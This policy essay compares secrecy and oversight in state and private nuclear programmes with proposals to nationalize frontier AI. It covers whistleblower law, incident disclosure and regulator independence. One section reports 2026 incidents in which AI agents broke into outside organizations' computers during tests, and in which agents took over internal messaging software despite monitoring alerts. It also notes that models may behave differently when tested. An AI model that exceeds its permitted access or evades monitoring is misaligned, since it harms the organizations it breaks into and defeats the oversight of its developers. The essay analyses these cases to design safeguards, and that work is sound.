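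Officials who already test AI for the government seem nervous about speaking. Their centre, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to the White House. Two former officials described the arrangement to reporters anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November Trump also directed contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information about their government work and to cooperate with it on the answers, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This could make the official answers less candid, though it does not stop individual whistleblowers from contacting Congress.

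Secrecy rules can also bind workers after they leave. Former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped a comparable threat to Kokotajlo's money within about a week of the first news reports.

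A dissenter who wants to leave quietly needs somewhere to work. California courts do not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors, which helps AI researchers move between companies, as Coxon did before he resigned from Anthropic. Under soft nationalization they could still move, but a researcher who lost government clearance would be shut out of classified work at every company. Under a centralized project there would be no domestic competitor to join, and secrecy laws would prevent researchers from taking what they knew to a foreign one. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, but he was able to return to university physics in Britain. An AI researcher might find it harder to continue frontier research outside a centralized project, because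 few universities could afford the computers.

The public laboratories that Schneier and Sanders propose would leave more room for dissent than a full merger, because managers have a reason to listen to staff who can leave for Google.

### Whistleblower bills in Congress

No federal law yet protects AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe to be a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Companies could not force them to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration. The bill offers no reward to whistleblowers, unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud.

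In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence bill usually passes, but this year's faces an "uncertain and politically complicated future", according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to it at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). A third version of the protections is in the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft.

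If none of these passes by early January, supporters will have to start again in the new Congress. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection could win enough votes from both parties to override a veto, though he is less sure of this than of support for protecting model weights from theft.

California's existing law, SB 53, protects fewer people and fewer warnings. The danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law now mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon trained models, so he might not have qualified.

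Grassley's bill would help someone in Coxon's position more than someone in a secret government laboratory. It would protect workers from retaliation by their employers, but it would not permit them to publish classified information. If nationalization put frontier AI under the same secrecy as nuclear weapons, Congress would also have to decide which outsiders could hear a warning and make sure that some of them did not answer to the president.

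## State and private programmes under different oversight

A warning is only useful if it reaches someone who is free to act on it. After 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship under a policy called glasnost, or openness, Soviet citizens had more such people to warn, even though the state still owned the reactors and weapons plants.

### The Soviet Union under glasnost

In June 1989 Soviet officials admitted the 1957 explosion near Kyshtym, and that November Soviet specialists described it to foreign experts in Vienna. By then the admission did the government little harm, because Zhores Medvedev had published most of the story a decade earlier. The government was less open about secrets it still needed. It never officially dropped the tainted-meat explanation for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths, because the truth would have exposed the germ weapons programme, although a Soviet newspaper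 was challenging that explanation by 1990.

Public protest had more effect on reactors. In January 1988 the government cancelled a nuclear power station near Krasnodar, in southern Russia, after local people objected. Later that year Lithuanian protesters helped stop a third reactor at Ignalina, and in August 1990 Ukraine's parliament banned new reactors. The same ministries still wanted these stations, but local newspapers could now print the arguments against them.

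Public protest also affected the weapons programme. In February 1989 underground tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, used a live television appearance to call a protest meeting. Those who came founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the American and Soviet test sites, and it collected more than a million signatures. By the movement's count, the authorities cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year. The last test at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991. The movement did not end Soviet testing by itself, as the military exploded one more device in October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Gorbachev suspended all tests a year later.

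Economic collapse seems a poor explanation for the cancelled reactors, though it probably made the military readier to give up tests. The Soviet Union was running out of money after world oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a ministry that could not afford a power station had less reason to fight for it. But the Krasnodar decision came about two years before the economy began to shrink, and poverty later became a reason to return to nuclear power. Because they were short of electricity, Ukraine lifted its ban in 1993 and Armenia restarted a reactor in 1995 that it had closed after the 1988 earthquake.

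The effects of other changes are harder to separate from those of freer newspapers. The first competitive elections came in March 1989, many protesters in the republics wanted independence from Moscow as well as clean air, and relations with the United States were improving. The glasnost years show that a state owner can disclose more and back down under pressure, but not which of these changes mattered most.

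### One agency to promote and police

The US Atomic Energy Commission operated in a country with elections, courts and a free press, but it still hid inconvenient findings. It took over the American bomb plants in 1947, and from 1954 it was responsible for both promoting and regulating private nuclear power.

In 1964 the commission asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update an estimate of the worst accident a power reactor could have. The original study had estimated 3,400 deaths, and the new calculations put the toll as high as 45,000. The commission withheld the work until 1973, when critics threatened to sue for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Private utilities owned the power stations, but the state wanted the industry to grow and concealed this danger.

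The commission treated two of its own scientists badly when they questioned its radiation limits. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had worked on plutonium in the Manhattan Project, ran biomedical research at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Arthur Tamplin worked under him. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed 400,000 American infants and fetuses. Tamplin checked the claim and estimated about 4,000 deaths. According to both men, commission officials wanted Tamplin to publish his criticism of Sternglass without his own estimate.

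Gofman and Tamplin then turned to the federal limit on public exposure to radiation, which allowed an average dose of 0.17 rem a year (the rem is an older unit of radiation dose). By 1970 they had calculated that 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer every year if everyone received that dose, and they wanted a limit at least ten times lower. The commission reasonably answered that power stations released far less than the limit allowed. But Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff, while denying that this was a punishment. Gofman left in 1973 after the commission stopped paying for his cancer research.

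A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question in 1972. Its most likely estimate was about 6,000 deaths a year, roughly a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's figure, but it agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high. By then the commission had proposed holding releases from power stations to about a hundredth of the old limit. Gofman and Tamplin's warning damaged their careers, but it helped to change the rules because their calculations were not classified, so senators, reporters and other scientists could take them up.

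In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Energy Reorganization Act gave the development of nuclear power to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and public safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). Accidents soon overwhelmed the regulator's staff. In March 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant. In 1979 a reactor at the privately owned Three Mile Island station partly melted. Licensing slowed after both accidents. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a preprint on American reactor regulation, finds that reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer safety events. Thorough reviews may have made those reactors safer, but many of the reactors were also newer.

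A president can restore part of a dual mandate without merging any agencies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*, the order directs the commission to weigh nuclear energy's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety, instead of concentrating on reducing risk. The commission must therefore consider whether nuclear plants get built, although it has none of its own.

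The 1974 reform also left out the nuclear weapons plants. The agency that made the plutonium continued to inspect itself, and Congress did not create an outside board to oversee the plants until 1988. The board can make recommendations but cannot order a plant to close.

### Hanford and Mayak

The historian Kate Brown compared two of these plutonium plants in *Plutopia* (2013). Hanford, in Washington state, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, and Mayak made it for the first Soviet bomb. Each government built a town for the plant's staff, Richland in America and Ozersk in the Urals, with good wages, schools and shops. Brown argues that the residents accepted secrecy and health risks in return for this prosperity. She estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity into its surroundings over about four decades.

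On a night in December 1949, Hanford's managers deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, several hundred times as much as later escaped from Three Mile Island. The military wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants by their emissions. The managers did not warn the people downwind, who could have stopped drinking fresh milk. The public learned of the experiment in 1986, when the Energy Department released 19,000 pages of records after pressure from local journalists and campaigners.

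The 1949 experiment at Hanford stayed secret for more than 36 years, longer than the Kyshtym explosion, which Soviet officials concealed for just under 32. General Electric, a private company, ran Hanford under contract, and its managers kept the secret as well as any ministry could have. Classification bound both the contractor and the government, so neither Congress nor the free press knew about the experiment or could question it.

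The plants differed much more in how they treated their workers. In the worst years around 1950, the average worker in Mayak's reactor or chemical plant received about 100 rem a year, while the average Hanford worker received only a few rem over a career. Mayak also poured waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. Hanford discharged its cooling water into the Columbia, which is large enough to dilute it heavily. Later studies linked radiation along the Techa to leukaemia and other cancers. A federal study of 3,440 people who had grown up near Hanford found no link between their estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease, though many residents do not accept this finding.

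Brown's comparison is most useful as evidence about secrecy, since state ownership and classification led to long concealment in both countries. The difference in workers' doses must have another cause. Wealth is a likely one, because the Soviet Union was building its plant just after a ruinous war. Unlike Soviet officials, American officials also had to worry that an injured worker could eventually go to court or to a newspaper.

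### The report on the Windscale fire

Eleven days after the explosion near Kyshtym, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on England's north-west coast. Like the Kyshtym plant, the reactor belonged to the state and made material for bombs, so the two accidents are about as closely matched as any in history.

Harold Macmillan's British government wanted a working hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could prevent it. To produce tritium for the bomb, managers loaded the reactor with new cartridges and used fuel with thinner cooling fins, which reduced the margin of safety. On October 10, 1957, staff found that part of the core was burning. They put the fire out with water the next day, knowing this might cause an explosion.

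Windscale's staff measured radioactive iodine in local milk, and within about three days the authorities began stopping its sale. The ban eventually covered about 200 square miles of farmland. British officials disclosed the immediate danger much faster than Soviet officials, who were moving villagers away from Mayak at the time without telling them why. British newspapers would have reported the fire, and farmers would have noticed if nobody collected their milk, but officials also chose to warn people before anyone could prove harm.

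They were much less open about the causes. Sir William Penney, who led Britain's bomb programme, finished an inquiry within about two weeks. Macmillan refused to publish the report because he was trying to persuade the US Congress to share nuclear secrets with Britain again, and feared that a frank account would help his opponents there. Parliament received a shorter version that blamed poor instruments and the operators' errors of judgement. The full report came out in January 1988. Macmillan withheld it for reasons of rivalry between states, and this seems to have worked, because the US signed a nuclear agreement with Britain in July 1958.

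Penney's position was also awkward because he led the bomb programme, whose demands had helped to cause the accident he was investigating. In 1959 Parliament created an outside inspectorate for nuclear power stations but exempted the authority that ran Windscale. As in the United States after 1974, lawmakers gave civilian reactors independent inspectors and left the weapons sites to supervise themselves.

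### Two nuclear navies

The American and Soviet navies each built roughly 200 or more nuclear submarines during the Cold War and kept their work secret, but their accident records are very different.

Three reactor accidents on Soviet submarines alone killed at least 27 people. In 1961 a cooling pipe failed on K-19, which the navy had rushed into service to match American missile submarines. The reactor had no backup cooling system, so crew members built one from spare pipes, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Nine of K-27's crew died after its experimental reactor failed in 1968. In 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid too far and set off an explosion that killed ten.

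The US Navy has never reported a death from a reactor accident on one of its ships. It lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968, with 228 men, but neither sinking released enough radiation to harm anyone. After Thresher sank, the Navy began to certify every part that keeps the sea out of a submarine, and it has not lost a certified submarine. Much of the evidence about Thresher stayed secret until a retired submarine captain sued for it and began to receive the files in 2020.

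Ownership was the same in both countries, but the American success is not straightforward evidence for independent oversight either. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme for three decades, and for much of that time he also held a post at the Atomic Energy Commission. This dual mandate allowed him to send a request from one office and approve it in the other.

Several features of Rickover's office could explain why it worked. He was responsible for each reactor for its whole life, so he could not pass a bad design to someone else. His engineers could keep a ship in port even when officers wanted it at sea. He interviewed every officer who applied to run a reactor, and he preferred a proven type of reactor to faster experimental ones. Powerful friends in Congress kept him on active duty long past the usual retirement age. Since 1982 the head of the programme has served an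 eight-year term, which is longer than a president can expect to keep a defence secretary.

The Soviet navy had capable engineers too, but its shipyards worked to deadlines set by the party leadership, and its officers found it hard to refuse a submarine with known faults. The navy was also trying to catch up with a richer rival, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to management.

Despite the good safety record, outsiders have to trust the Navy's account of its own reactors, and a less careful successor to Rickover could lower the standards for years before anyone noticed. Rickover himself accepted tens of thousands of dollars in gifts from a submarine builder, and the Navy secretary censured him for it in 1985. A national AI project could copy his long tenure and his power to stop a launch, but the proven design would be harder to copy because AI developers have nothing as well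 understood as a pressurized-water reactor.

### Public and private owners under one law

The effect of ownership is easier to isolate in ordinary American industries, where cities and companies run the same kinds of facilities under the same laws. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities among 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The study adjusted for each facility's size or type, its previous violations, the state and year, and the wealth and ethnic make-up of the county.

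| Outcome | Publicly owned compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent, Clean Air Act violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a Clean Air Act violation | 1% less likely | No |
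| A fine as part of that sanction | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some of the gaps look larger than they are. For power plants and hospitals, the chance of a violation rose by only about one percentage point. The biggest difference at the water utilities was in testing and reporting, which matter most for disclosure and which managers control more fully than the quality of a river.

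Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A private firm can often pass the cost of compliance to its customers, while the head of a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or charges. Regulators also have less power over a public agency, since a fine takes money from the public they are supposed to protect, and they cannot easily close a city's only waterworks. A public agency can also ask its political allies for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost several disputes under the Endangered Species Act over the Tellico Dam, but Congress then passed a law that let it finish the dam.

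The study is limited because it could not assign owners at random, and governments may end up with the plants that no company wants. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the differences in compliance were no longer statistically significant. Most of the public owners were local, and only 15 of the 3,102 power plants were federal, so the results may apply better to small towns with tight budgets than to a national laboratory with billions of dollars. Congress might pay for everything such a laboratory needed, but regulators would probably find it even harder to punish than a waterworks if the president considered it vital to national security. Indiana University's summary of the study, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), reports one researcher's view that privatization is not the only remedy, and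 suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has confronted both state and private owners. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, under pressure from the commission, shut all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and the last did not restart until 2007. In 1987 the commission ordered a private utility to shut its Peach Bottom station after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

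*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) studies the sale of American nuclear reactors to firms that would compete in open electricity markets. Price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors this way around 2000. Although called "public utilities", the sellers were mostly private companies, and the sales moved no reactors out of state ownership. They did change the owner's reasons for running a plant well, because a utility under this kind of price regulation earns a return on the capital it has invested, whether or not it runs the plant efficiently (*Unbundling the Atom*, 2019). The study therefore does not compare state with private ownership, though writers on nuclear safety often cite it as evidence that private ownership is safer.

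Hausman measured the change in safety at the plants that were sold, then subtracted the change over the same years at the plants that were not. This removes any trend that affected the whole industry. Unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses all appeared to fall after the sales, though Hausman acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the same sales raised generation by ten percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the apparent safety gains did not come from running the reactors less.

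The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a published comment (2019). Even in Lei and Tsai's results, there is no sign that competition made the reactors more dangerous, as many people had feared it would.

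Hausman's explanation depends on oversight. A reactor that sells power in a market earns nothing while it stands idle, and the regulator can close it if it becomes unsafe, so the owner makes more money by maintaining it well. She warns that the result might disappear under a weaker regulator or at a plant that was about to close anyway. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which an owner would pay only part of the cost. AI companies have no comparable oversight, since no inspector can routinely shut down a training run.

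The state-owned company EDF runs all of France's nuclear power stations, but local groups monitor some more closely than others. Bizet (2017) found that closer monitoring made managers comply more closely with the rules on reporting incidents, but had no effect on how carefully they ran the plant. If that holds for AI, outside monitors could lead a laboratory to report more of its accidents without reducing how many occur.

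### What the AI companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies competed with one another, were covered by a free press and had few outside inspectors. That summer and autumn, several of them found that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during training or testing. The companies themselves decided whom to tell and when.

OpenAI's agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in. On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had carried out the attack, that its staff had contained it, and that the company did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had also told the police. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer.

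According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring had raised alarms about the agents several times. On June 27 an alert led staff to agents that were using internal software to pass messages, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken control of the software. They disconnected it and let testing resume two days later. A new alert on July 19 led investigators to stolen Hugging Face passwords. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced this on July 21. The August essay for left-wing organizers is therefore right that Hugging Face spotted the intrusion first, but wrong that OpenAI's monitoring detected nothing. OpenAI's staff had noticed earlier misconduct and underestimated it, much as Soviet managers underestimated the warnings from Leningrad and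 Ignalina.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the start of the attack. OpenAI did not know for most of that time that its agents were responsible, so the ten days mainly reflect how poorly it monitored them. The Medicare case is a better test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned |
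|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare | June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 10 | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 24 | July 27, for those it could reach | July 30 |
| Google and three companies | May | Google or its testing contractor, in July | Before September 18 | September 18, after a newspaper asked |

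An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics website on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses papers a minister presented to parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing an address the Medicare agency keeps for security tips from the public. The agent had read program files and created a test file, but OpenAI said it had found no sign that anyone's medical records were exposed.

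OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then the company had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Hugging Face could report its own attack without OpenAI's help, but the Australian government could not because it had not noticed anything.

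The Australian officials were slow as well. Nobody read the email for a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Medicare agency's security chief also said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to repair the website, but both the private company and the public agency had reasons to keep the incident quiet. The correspondence became public through a senator's request.

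Anthropic acted faster once it started checking its records. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted the check. Anthropic says that it began the review on July 23, stopped its hacking tests the same day, found three break-ins the next day and started telling the victims on July 27. It disclosed the break-ins publicly on July 30. But IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* dates the earliest cases to April, so Anthropic had missed them for about three months. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed either.

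Google, by contrast, chose not to announce similar incidents. In May, one of its Gemini models entered the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, a security firm also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Irregular alerted Google at the end of July and that Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. In Google's account, reported in the Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, the company detected the incidents itself and informed the affected companies. Google argued that it had nothing to announce because the break-ins had caused no harm and the model had stopped on its own each time. Meta had already disclosed its own incident by September, and Sabin (2026),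 in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes Google as one of the last AI laboratories that had not reported a security lapse.

These companies all had private owners, and several used the same testing contractor. Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents, while Google said nothing for about seven weeks and might have stayed silent if no reporter had called. Private ownership left the decision to disclose to each company's managers, and competition did not lead them all to the same choice.

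The slowest of these disclosures took months, while those about the American and Soviet plutonium plants took decades. The comparison favours the companies because it omits any incidents that a developer has not found or has chosen not to report. The known break-ins also did little lasting damage, which made them easier to admit than the poisoning of a river, and no secrecy law stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from publishing. If a classified government laboratory's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company could still have announced the intrusion, but the laboratory's staff might have needed permission to admit responsibility.

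OpenAI has since changed its behaviour without changing owners. The company told the Australian inquiry that it now monitors models in real time during training and will notify victims before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* says the company reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Parliamentary questions and bad publicity may have been enough to produce this improvement. The policy is still voluntary, though, and Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to disclose because a law would set "clear expectations".

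## Which safeguards the current proposals contain

The nuclear and AI cases point to eight safeguards, such as a legal duty to disclose incidents, and none of the current proposals contains all eight. Four of the safeguards could make a project less likely to race, and the other four mostly help outsiders find out what it is doing.

### Safeguards that could slow a race

The congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AI wanted it to be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under that mandate, its managers would fail if a rival finished first. A safer mandate would require managers to build useful systems that pass specified tests, and would not base their pay or performance reviews on launch dates or the lead over China. Like Chernobyl's director with his electricity quota, an AI manager whose bonus depended on a launch would have a reason to proceed despite a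 failed test.

A laboratory's budget can reward speed even when its mandate does not. A laboratory that depends on licence fees loses income whenever it delays a model. Congress could fix the laboratory's budget several years ahead, so that a pause would not reduce its funding. Inspectors need the same protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget in fees from the plants it regulates, which have to pay regardless of its findings. A fixed fee on every large AI developer could fund AI inspectors in the same way. A percentage of AI revenue would be worse, because a slowdown would shrink the inspectors' budget.

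A separate safety regulator can slow a project whose managers want to hurry, but only if it can refuse permission. It would need its own staff and computers, since nobody can judge a model from documents alone, and its head must not report to the official who runs the project. The law must also specify what happens when the regulator is late, because a shortage of inspectors causes delay if the developer has to wait for an answer and lets dangerous models through if it doesn't.

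Secure tenure means that politicians who want the project finished cannot dismiss the regulator for getting in the way. Laws usually provide this through long fixed terms and a short list of grounds for dismissal. The US Supreme Court has recently made such protection much harder to give.

### Safeguards that mostly improve disclosure

Outside inspectors need to observe AI systems during training and internal use, long before the public sees them. Testers used to receive only the final model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened earlier in development. Some dangers also come from a company's procedures, for example when its monitoring misses some copies of a model in use, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes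 a test. Apollo would gain testing work if companies accepted its argument, but OpenAI's own account of the summer supports it.

Compulsory incident reports should go to the legislature, because the officials who run a project may prefer to keep its accidents secret. A general duty to report is not enough. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", yet Hanford's deliberate release of radioactive iodine stayed secret for decades. An AI law would have to list the events that must be reported, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and require that reports reach members of both parties within a set number of hours.

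Staff need a protected way to take a warning past their own managers, and someone who is obliged to answer it. Whistleblower law gives only patchy protection to people who warn of dangers that are not yet illegal. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disputes a technical decision can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the outcome.

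Narrow classification means keeping secret only what would help a thief or an attacker. American nuclear weapons data are secret from the moment anyone produces them, even before an official has seen them. The same rule for AI would cover a researcher's private notes on a model's faults. A narrower rule would classify the model weights, the security arrangements and any instructions for making weapons, but not test methods, accident counts or arguments about risk. It would also help if someone other than the project's managers decided what to classify.

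These four measures may not make managers more careful, just as closer monitoring did not at French nuclear plants. Disclosure can still reduce racing indirectly if a rival can see that a project has stopped.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, has five members who serve seven-year terms. Congress allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that their continued service did not fit his administration's priorities.

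On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone. The president cannot carry out the laws without officers, and he can answer for their conduct only if he can dismiss them. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules, investigates businesses and takes them to court, all of which is executive work. In 1935 the Court had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal because it considered their work closer to legislating and judging. It has now overruled whatever remained of that decision.

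Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists other agencies whose protection is in doubt, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the obvious model for an AI regulator, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' complaints of retaliation. The ruling therefore weakens protection for staff who speak up as well as for regulators.

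The Court left room for exceptions. An office that uses no executive power may still have members protected from removal, and the Federal Reserve may be a special case because it resembles the early national banks. In a narrow ruling the same day, the Court held that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case when Trump fired her (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett found the two decisions hard to reconcile. In an opinion quoted by Talking Points Memo, she summarized *Slaughter* as giving the president full control over any agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to stop a training run would plainly be executing such a mandate.

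Congress therefore probably cannot protect an inspector from dismissal by the president if that inspector can halt a project, but it might be able to protect one who only investigates and reports. In 1976 the Court said that Congress could give purely investigative work to officers it appoints itself, and *Slaughter* cites that passage. Congress already has the Government Accountability Office for such work, and the office's head serves a 15-year term and answers to Congress. The office could inspect an AI project and report its findings, but it could not stop the work, because a 1986 ruling bars its head from executing the laws. Investigators inside the executive branch are less secure. Sotomayor's list includes the Chemical Safety Board, although the board studies accidents and cannot fine anyone.

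The commissioners in Bernie Sanders's bill would have the same three protections as the members of the Federal Trade Commission. A court could well decide that the commissioners exercise executive power, because they would manage federal property to influence private companies, though a lawyer could argue that voting the government's shares does not enforce a law against anybody.

Firing an inspector just after a damaging report still hurts a president politically, provided the report is public. A president also cannot dismiss state officials. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". However, states generally cannot regulate a federal agency without Congress's permission, so nationalizing OpenAI would probably put it outside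 Bonta's authority.

### Pause rules for a centralized project

Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper has the most detailed safety plan for any of the public options. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any dangerous ability on a list. For emergencies, she would copy the system that American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

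A pause would work as follows:

1. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger asks a designated colleague to halt the training run. The colleague on duty has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within about an hour, the person who raised the alarm explains the reason to the project's auditors and to a separate team that estimates risk.
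3. If they find the danger credible, the case goes to the project's Board and a senior official within a few more hours.
4. The Board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training can resume, the technical team has to present evidence that it would be safe, and a large majority of the Board has to agree.

The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the first step, a short pause that any employee can start, to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. She admits that a disloyal employee could use it for sabotage, but thinks that requiring senior approval for longer pauses limits the damage.

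The Board would also vote before each training run, before staff used a finished model, and before anyone gave the model new powers such as internet access. Each time, the developers would have to show that the next step was safe, whereas the usual practice is to let them proceed unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a watertight safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably mean long pauses. Those pauses would slow a race, but they are also the main reason a government might drop the rules once the project had begun.

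Her Board would consist of civilian experts with binding authority from Congress. She contrasts it with the board that oversees the nuclear weapons plants, whose recommendations the Energy Department can reject. But the paper came out nine months before *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the Board's power to refuse permission would now expose its members to dismissal. If the Senate had to confirm members, as it does for the nuclear boards she uses as models, a hostile Senate could delay replacements but not keep dismissed members in office.

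The plan's other weakness is that its mandate would still reward being first, because Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government that starts such a project to want AGI before its adversaries. She tries to limit the damage by having an office outside the teams that build the models track China's progress, since the builders could use an exaggerated threat to justify going faster. Soviet biologists used a similar tactic to get money for their laboratories.

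Congress would learn of problems mainly through the twice-yearly reports of an inspector general, an official who audits a department from within. The public would see these reports within 60 days, with any secrets removed. But inspectors general are not secure in their jobs either. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

### Illinois's audit law

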